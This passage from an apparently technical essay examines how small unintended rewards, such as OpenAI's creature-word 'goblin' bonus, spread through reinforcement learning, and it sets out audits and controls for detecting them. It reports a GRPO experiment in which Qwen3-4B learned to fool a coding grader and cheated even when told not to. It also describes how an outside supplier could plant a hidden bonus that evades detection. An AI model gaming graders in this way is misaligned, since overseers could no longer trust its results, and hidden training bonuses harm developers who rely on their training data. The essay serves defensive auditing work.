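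Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that a default persona influences the model's behavior under every prompt. In their account, training changes this shared persona if the training prompt evokes a similar one, and otherwise mostly changes a local one. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits stayed more local when the training prompt's internal representation was further from that of the default persona. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

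On this account, goblin mentions should have stayed mostly under the Nerdy prompt. Earlier training may be one reason they did not. Zhao and colleagues first trained the goblin habit with no system prompt, then repeated the training under persona prompts. Mentions reached 72.8% under those prompts and 68.0% under others. The first stage alone had produced 46.4% under the other prompts, so the second stage added about 22 points there. Without the first stage, the same persona training produced only 0.4% under the other prompts.

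Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more readily than imitation does. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems whose grader the model could fool, always with an expert-programmer prompt. The model never cheated before training, but afterwards it cheated in 49.8% of its answers with that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. The setup differs from OpenAI's, because cheating earned as much reward as a correct solution and an expert programmer is a less distinctive persona than a nerdy mentor. But no one reused the model's outputs as data for later training, so the habit must have spread through the weights that all the prompts share.

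### Reused outputs and GPT-5.5

The habit could also spread through fine-tuning, because OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as training examples. Once the reward had made creature words more frequent, more of those examples contained them, and a model fine-tuned on the examples would be more likely to produce the words in its next round of reinforcement learning.

This loop raises the starting rate $p$ of the next run, and in the softmax form a tenfold increase in $p$ would cut the wait to about a tenth. The loop can also pass a habit to a model whose own training never rewards it, because the model can learn the habit by imitation.

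When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused, while most uses of "frog" were justified. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out Nerdy answers.

The increase in GPT-5.5 is limited evidence for the loop, because it could have come from the reused outputs, the personality reward, or both. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and the company does not say whether that training still included the reward. OpenAI also does not report how many examples were affected or describe a training run without them. The training curves show the words spreading during reinforcement learning, but the data loop's contribution, though plausible, has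 not been measured.

### Starting rate, gap, share and growth

The text of OpenAI's account leaves out most of the quantities that a forecast would need.

| Quantity | What OpenAI states | What it does not state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate $p$ | Relative increases only | The share of responses with the words, before or after training |
| Reward gap | Positive in 76.2% of audited datasets | Its size, the scale of the rewards, and how training normalized them |
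| Share of training $f$ | Nerdy's 2.5% share of ChatGPT responses | The share of training tasks that used the personality reward |
| Growth | A nearly equal proportional rise with and without the prompt | The number of updates, and the rise in a run without the reward |

The word "goblin" was probably very rare at the start of training. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for sampling responses with a chosen property, includes a book-review task in which "goblin" appears in about 0.011% of responses, or one in 9,000. This gives only a sense of scale, since the figure doesn't come from OpenAI's training. At that rate, a run of 102,400 rollouts would contain about 11 responses with the word, too few for take-off, judging by the puzzle experiments. But OpenAI's runs may have been far larger, and the Nerdy prompt probably made goblins more likely from the start.

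Low rates also make such a habit easy for outsiders to miss. A 175% increase from 0.011% gives about one response in 3,300, and at that rate a test with 200 prompts would find no goblin 94% of the time. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, the online post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported that about an hour of single prompts had produced no goblins. The post cited this as evidence against a cause in training, and a link to OpenAI's account was added later.

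The size of the gap would matter more here than for an explicit bonus in an all-correct group, because a personality score probably varies with many features of an answer. If the scores in a group had a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 would give answers with creature words a lead of about 0.1 under GRPO, compared with 3 for a lone commented program among eight correct ones. OpenAI does not name its algorithm, so this calculation is only an illustration.

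Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of the responses users received, but the personality reward could have applied to a much larger or smaller share of the training tasks. Without knowing that share, we can't infer the reward gap from the growth of the words, because a small gap on many tasks and a large gap on a few would fit the same curve.

### Removing the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The drop came from withdrawing a prompt that elicited the words, so it didn't require a change to the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored the words and filtered out data that contained them.

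These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. As soon as employees tested it in Codex, they noticed how often it mentioned goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without the ban.

An instruction of this kind can hide a habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept every harmful request, and it still accepted 26.2% of them when told to refuse. ChatGPT also kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI's first measures. In May 2026, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* described a long conversation about a presentation in which ChatGPT brought up a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "filesystem goblin". One conversation can't show how often this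 happened, and this one took place before the changes to training could have reached many users. OpenAI does not appear to have published mention rates for any later model, so it isn't known how well the removal worked.

While training a model to pick up the goblin habit under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Zhao and colleagues penalized changes in its behavior with no system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. A similar penalty in the GRPO experiment nearly eliminated cheating under every prompt and kept most of the accuracy gain. An ordinary drift penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating but lost much of that gain. The method could help keep a personality's quirks from spreading, but a bonus that applies to ordinary prompts would be harder to handle because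 the trainer wants the model to change on those prompts.

### From a visible accident to a hidden bonus

The case shows that a preference nobody intended can shape a large commercial model amid all its other training, which the laboratory results had left in doubt. It doesn't establish the minimum bonus or minimum share needed for this to happen. It also doesn't show how often such accidents matter, because habits that nobody notices don't get investigated. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses another unintended reward at OpenAI, which the company judged unlikely to have had substantial effects.

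A deliberate bonus would probably be harder to detect. "Goblin" is an odd word that users laughed at and anyone could search for. Even so, OpenAI measured its rise in November and found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4 several months later. A preference for one of two equally good libraries would prompt few complaints, and someone would have to suspect the library before running a same-task comparison. The creature-word habit also covered more than the two words OpenAI originally counted, so a filter for only those two would have missed others, such as "pigeon".

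An outsider's deliberate bonus might not spread as well. OpenAI's reward was part of the company's own training, and its effects could build up over several releases. An outsider who supplies one environment controls only that environment's tasks, perhaps for a single run. But the outsider could choose a trait that the model already shows in one response out of ten and reward it on every correct answer, whereas the personality reward favored creature words in only about three quarters of the datasets. If the developer then reused the model's correct solutions as training data, the trait would pass into the next model without further help from the outsider. Checks for correctness would not filter it out, because those solutions would all be correct.

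## Testing a training setup for amplification

OpenAI traced the creature words to a reward only after the affected models had shipped. A team about to train on environments it did not write can sample the policy and score the samples before changing any weights, to check whether correct solutions receive different rewards. It can then do a short training run with a planted trait to measure how quickly such a difference would change the model's behavior in its setup.

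Environments from outside sources often have faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a system trained on many environments, reports merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one run. Among open collections, it reports that R2E-Gym had tasks with empty problem statements and that SWE-Gym left the official fix visible in the project's version history. Faults like these let a model cheat or leave it nothing to solve. A small bonus for correct work does neither, so finding such a bonus requires a separate check.

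### Rewards among correct rollouts

The easiest check is to sample the policy on the supplier's tasks, keep the correct rollouts and list the distinct rewards they received. If the reward is documented as pass or fail, the list should contain a single value. A second value, even 1.001, needs an explanation. The team should read the raw numbers, since a dashboard that rounds to two decimals would show both 1 and 1.001 as 1.00.

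An explicit bonus is exact, so seeing it once is enough to detect it. For a trait with rate $p$, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about $3/p$ correct rollouts, or 300 at a rate of 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. How rare a trait is worth catching depends on the planned run. The puzzle experiments suggest that about 15 informative groups would give a trait a one in ten chance of taking off under GRPO with division by the standard deviation. If the run will have $M$ rollouts in all-correct groups from this environment, a trait with rate $15/M$ would produce about 15 informative groups, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about $M/5$ correct rollouts. The 15-group figure comes from very small models, so $M/5$ is only a guide to the size of the audit.

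The team has to judge correctness without the supplier's verifier, and can use stricter tests or a second answer checker instead. If it keeps only the rollouts that the verifier passed, the team won't see a bonus that takes the form of a higher pass rate. Running the same program through the verifier several times exposes flaky tests, but not a verifier that rejects one notation every time. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, mostly written in a language, format or notation that the checker did not handle. Each such rejection favors the notation that the checker accepts.

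Counting wrong rejections also limits the hidden bonus for every trait at once, including traits nobody has thought of. Suppose the verifier rejects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of correct rollouts. A trait gains most if it never fails, so that the other rollouts account for all the rejections. Then

$$\text{pass-rate advantage} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-p},$$

which is about $\varepsilon$ for a rare trait. If the verifier rejects none of 3,000 correct rollouts, $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Under GRPO, an advantage of 0.1 percentage points gives an average lead of about 0.003. At the learning speed of 0.6 used earlier, the trait would need about 60,000 updates to grow from 1% to 50%.

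This limit applies only to the policy the team sampled, and training changes the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The supplier might also update the environment after the audit. The team should therefore freeze the version it checked and repeat the check on rollouts from the training run. *Avalon-M1* describes auditing the environments before training, but says the real test came during training.

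### Comparing candidate traits

If the verifier often rejects correct work, the limit is too loose to be useful, and the team has to find out which correct solutions fail. To do this, the team can compare pass rates on the same task for solutions with and without a specific trait, as OpenAI did for creature words.

To tell a pass rate $s_1$ from a pass rate $s_2$, each arm of the comparison needs about

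$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)\big]}{(s_1-s_2)^2}$$

rollouts. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 96% against 95%, the formula gives about 6,700. A standard correction for counts raises that to 6,900, so 7,000 per arm is a sensible plan. The right-hand column of the table shows the cost of testing 1,000 candidate traits while keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5%.

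| Pass rates compared | Rollouts per arm, one trait | Rollouts per arm, 1,000 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 430 | 1,300 |
| 99% and 98% | 2,300 | 7,100 |
| 96% and 95% | 6,700 | 20,600 |
| 96% and 95.9% | 610,000 | 1,900,000 |

It is hard to get equal numbers of rollouts with and without the trait when the trait is rare. If 1% of rollouts show the trait, distinguishing 96% from 95% takes about 3,050 rollouts with the trait, or about 305,000 in total. The team can instead instruct the model to show the trait in half of its samples. For a trait such as commenting, the team can also add comments to correct programs and score both versions, so that the two versions differ only in their comments.

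Rollouts for the same task tend to fail together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight. If the two arms used different tasks, this correlation would multiply the required sample size by $1+7\times0.53$, or 4.7. Using the same tasks in both arms cancels much of the shared variation when the arms are compared.

Testing for an unknown trait creates a multiple-comparison problem. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, 1,000 harmless traits would produce about 50 alarms. The stricter threshold used for the right-hand column prevents this but requires roughly three times as much testing. A team can also search one half of its rollouts for suspicious traits and test only those on the other half. But no threshold helps if the list omits the trait that matters. That trait may be a combination, and 1,000 traits form about 500,000 pairs. A good list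 starts with features that could affect the verifier's output, such as imported packages, memory use, running time, network access and notation. Of the checks described here, only limiting the total rate of wrong rejections doesn't depend on guessing the trait.

### Planting a trait

An audit that finds no problems doesn't show how strongly the setup would amplify a bonus it missed. To measure this, the team can plant a harmless trait that a text search can find, such as a particular word in a comment, and give correct rollouts a known bonus for showing it. The test should use the same algorithm, group size, filters and drift penalty as the real training run. The team should discard the resulting model and its outputs so that the planted habit doesn't reach later training.

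A baseline and three variations cover the main quantities. Each prediction is the number of updates until half the rollouts show the trait, calculated from the growth equations with groups of eight, a policy that solves every task and a learning speed of 0.6.

| Setting | Bonus | Share of tasks | Starting rate | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.01 | 100% | 10% | 11 | 2,200 |
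| Larger bonus | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 11 | 220 |
| Smaller share | 0.01 | 10% | 10% | 110 | 22,000 |
| Rarer trait | 0.01 | 100% | 1% | 73 | 18,000 |

If the larger bonus hardly changes the timing, the setup is enlarging small bonuses. If it makes growth about ten times faster, the setup is leaving the bonus at its original size. Under Dr. GRPO, the equations predict a flat curve after 100 updates at a bonus of 0.01, so the team learns little from seeing one. It should test larger bonuses instead and extrapolate to smaller ones.

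Planting different words is an awkward way to vary the starting rate, because the words may also differ in how well they suit the task. Light fine-tuning on examples can set different starting rates for a single trait, as Clay and colleagues did with their film line.

Take-off needs to be defined in advance, because otherwise an observer could pick a convenient step on a noisy curve. Wang and colleagues tracked two smoothed signals, the average extra reward from the planted bias and the share of high-scoring responses that showed it. They found the first step at which both signals passed their thresholds, and repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds. They used the most common step as the take-off point, and the earliest and latest steps as an interval. The interval ran from step 68 to 79 in their fastest case, but from 301 to 443 for a layout that spread gradually. When the bonus is 0.01,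 the average extra reward can't exceed that amount, so the share of high-scoring responses that show the bias is the more useful signal.

The team can detect growth before take-off by pooling several batches and tracking the log-odds of the trait. At a rate of 1%, a batch of 512 rollouts contains only about five with the trait, but 20 batches contain about 100. That is enough to measure the log-odds to within about 0.1, so a rise from 1% to 1.5% would stand out.

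Three quantities belong in the log, separately for each environment:

- **Trait rate**, for the planted trait and for every candidate from the audit.
- **Reward variance among correct rollouts**, at full precision. With a bonus $b$ it equals $b^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait rate among those rollouts.
- **Share of all-correct groups**, computed from correctness and not from the total reward.

Low variance in the hidden reward late in training can mean that the trait is absent or that it is universal, and only the trait rate distinguishes the two. For a bonus of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.001 when the trait rate is 1%, 0.005 at 50% and 0.001 again at 99%. In Prime Intellect's runs, the variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked within two steps of the word appearing in half the texts, then fell back toward zero.

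*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends saving every rollout in full with the score for each reward component. A team can then search old runs for a trait it had not thought of at the time. Component scores are available only if the environment reports them, and a supplier's verifier may return only a total.

Some results from a small model carry over to a large one. The arithmetic that turns rewards into advantages is the same at any size, so a test on a one-billion-parameter model can show whether a filter or normalization step works as intended. The starting rate, success rate and learning speed have to be measured on the large model. Sampling is enough to measure the starting rate and success rate. A short planted run, or the speed at which the large model's success rate rises, gives a rough estimate of the learning speed.

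Matching these quantities still doesn't guarantee the same result. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter model on identical saved rollouts with identical rewards. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.9. A model's response to a given reward therefore depends on its weights as well as on the samples it produces. So if a small model fails to learn the planted trait, that is weak evidence that the large one would be safe.

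### Random rewards and the control run

A trait can spread without a bonus, so a run with a planted bonus means little without a control run that has none. In the best-known example, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and gave each response a random reward of 1 or 0, with equal odds. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with true rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

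The model also wrote more code after training with random rewards, although no reward favored it. The share of answers that included Python code, which the model could not run, rose from 65% to 95.6%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0% of the time, so the increase in code could account for much of the gain in accuracy. With true rewards, the share of code also rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. A team testing a bonus for code would therefore have seen code increase in the random-reward control too.

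The same random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and researchers disagree about why Qwen improved. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, usually to 20% either way. Random rewards push that probability up as often as down. Once it has moved 20% in one direction, clipping cancels further pushes in that direction but allows pushes back. A token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 100%, so clipping limits how far it falls but not how far it rises. As a result, likely tokens become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, code did not spread in the same way over 650 steps, though some runs improved by chance.

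Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it. They also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the ordinary signal averages zero under random rewards, so a small but consistent effect from clipping could eventually exceed it. They attribute the gains to model strength, arguing that random rewards do less damage when most answers in a group are already correct, because few wrong answers can be rewarded by chance. A distilled Llama model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, while a weaker Qwen model did not improve in the same way. But under their formula the average push toward correct answers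 is still zero, so model strength is a better explanation for smaller losses than for gains.

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark published after Qwen's release, neither model completed any. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorized answers. Chen and colleagues treat their Llama result as evidence against contamination, though they note that the models behind that Llama had also seen MATH-500.

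Clay and colleagues emphasize the role of the training prompts. Random rewards helped Qwen when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. OLMo 3 lost ability with both sets. After training on the mathematics problems, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, though it mostly kept its other skills. The mathematics set was also much smaller, so the model repeated each prompt far more often. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of breadth from that of repetition.

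The newest results suggest that none of these explanations is complete. Mao and colleagues used freshly generated problems, which the models can't have memorized, and still found large gains in some OLMo-2 runs. The prompt mattered even when it contained no real problem. After training on random tokens preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They think the gains depend on abilities the model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

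The two sides disagree mostly about accuracy and are closer on habits than they appear. Shao and colleagues found that clipping made a common style more common, and Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the variety of the model's output. Either effect could raise the rate of an already frequent trait that earns no reward, on top of the rise from winner-take-all competition among correct solutions. A control must therefore use the same model, prompts and clipping as the planted run, and its result can't be used for another model family.

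A second control is useful under GRPO. In an all-correct group, a bonus both favors the trait and causes an update that would not otherwise happen. To separate these effects, the team can give the same bonus to randomly chosen correct rollouts, at the rate the trait occurs. In an all-correct group, this sham bonus is a random reward. If the trait grows equally in the sham and planted runs, the bonus for the trait is not the cause.

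Each control needs more than one run. In the experiment with shared rollouts, one of Mao and colleagues' 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. If the planted bonus shifts the trait by twice the typical spread between runs, about six runs per setting will detect it with the usual 80% probability. If it shifts the trait by one spread, 17 runs per setting are needed. Six runs for each of the four planted settings and two controls make 36 runs. At Prime Intellect's figures of $0.64 and 30 minutes per run for a 1-billion-parameter model, these would cost about $23 and take about 18 hours of computing. Some settings need longer runs, and runs on a production model cost far more.

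The control also shows how much a bonus reduces quality, which a comparison with the untrained model can miss. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training. Its score rose to 44.4 after training with a bonus for certain words, but to 47.4 after training without the bonus.

### Changes that weaken a bonus

Four changes to the setup follow from how the bonus works. The table's baseline is standard GRPO with groups of eight, where the trait's lead in an all-correct group is about 3.

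| Change | Effect on an explicit bonus of 0.01 | Effect on a bonus paid as a higher pass rate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round rewards to pass or fail | Removes it, if the threshold is right | None | Loss of partial credit |
| Drop all-correct groups by accuracy | Leaves a lead of about 0.02 in mixed groups | None | About three times the sampling at 95% success |
| Normalize over the batch | Leaves a lead of about 0.03, or more when failures are rare | Little | Small changes in accuracy |
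| Cap one supplier at 10% of tasks | Slows a shared habit about tenfold | Slows it about tenfold | Fewer tasks from that supplier |

Rounding should come first when the environment is supposed to be pass or fail, because it then loses no useful information. The team has to round in its own code and set the threshold below the lowest reward a correct rollout can get. If an environment gives 1.00 with the trait and 0.99 without it, a threshold of 1.00 would turn a bonus of 0.01 into a full point. In environments with partial credit, rounding removes information that helps the model learn hard tasks, as Clay and colleagues found with a competition problem.

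Rounding doesn't fix a verifier that passes correct programs more often when they show the trait. If the failures are random from one run to the next, the team can run the tests three times and accept a program that passes at least once. Pass rates of 96% with the trait and 95% without it then become 99.994% and 99.988%, and the difference shrinks from one percentage point to less than a hundredth of one. This triples the amount of testing and accepts more wrong programs that pass by luck. Averaging the three results instead would create small reward differences that GRPO would enlarge. Neither method helps if the verifier rejects the same correct program every time.

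Dropping all-correct groups removes the groups where a small bonus has its full effect. At a success rate of 95%, two thirds of groups are all correct, so filling a batch takes about three times as many rollouts. In the remaining groups, the lead of 0.02 would still take a trait from 1% to 50% in about 9,000 updates at a learning speed of 0.6. The filter must use a correctness field that excludes the bonus. If the team has already rounded the rewards, all-correct groups produce no advantages, so the filter adds no further protection.

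Normalizing over the batch keeps those groups but reduces their influence, and it made little difference to the results in the recommendation experiments by Li, Jiang and colleagues. It protects less as failures become rarer. Once the lead reaches 0.2, the same growth would take about 900 updates. This method suits environments where the team wants to keep partial credit, as long as enough tasks remain unsolved.

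Capping one supplier's share of the tasks slows the growth of habits from both kinds of bonus but doesn't prevent it. A habit confined to that supplier's tasks can still become nearly universal on them. The team should apply the cap after filtering, since a filter on reward variance can raise the supplier's share. It should also check whether different suppliers use the same code, because separate caps would not limit a flaw they share.

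### A worked decision

The environment, supplier and results in this example are invented. A team plans a run of 1,000 updates, each with 64 groups of eight, using standard GRPO. An outside supplier offers a set of bookkeeping tasks in Python that would make up 8% of the run. According to the documentation, rewards are pass or fail. The current policy solves 90% of the tasks.

The run would include 5,120 groups from this environment. About 2,200 of them, containing 17,600 rollouts, would be all correct. A fifth of those rollouts is about 3,500, so the team samples 4,000, and its own tests find 3,600 of them correct. Of these, the supplier's verifier gives 3,520 a reward of 1.000, 54 a reward of 1.004 and 26 a reward of 0.

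All 54 programs with the higher reward use Python's decimal module, and no other correct program does. The trait rate is therefore 1.5% and the bonus 0.004. At that rate, about 250 all-correct groups would be informative, far more than the roughly 50 that gave the puzzle models even odds. But at a learning speed of 0.6, the growth equation predicts a trait rate of only about 6% by the end of the run. The rate would be rising quickly by then, and a longer run could establish the habit. Growth would be faster if the policy also improved during training.

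The team doesn't have to decide which forecast is better, because the promised reward was pass or fail and rounding does no harm here. It sets the threshold at 0.5 in its own code. It also asks the supplier to explain the 1.004 and holds back the supplier's other environments until it has audited them.

That leaves the 26 rejections, which are 0.7% of the correct rollouts. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 1.1%, so no rare trait can have a pass-rate advantage of much more than one percentage point. If 8% of tasks gave a trait that advantage, it would need about 75,000 updates to go from 1% to 50%. The team decides that a trait-by-trait comparison isn't worth doing for a run of 1,000 updates.

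Before the main run, the team tests the rounding. It adds a bonus of 0.01, applied before the rounding step, for using a harmless word in comments. It then trains a small model six times with this bonus and six times without. If use of the word grows no faster with the bonus, the rounding works. If it grows faster, some part of the software is still using the unrounded reward, and the team fixes that before the main run. During the main run, the team logs how often programs use the decimal module, on the supplier's tasks and elsewhere. It repeats the audit if the rate on the supplier's tasks rises well above the rate in a run without those tasks.
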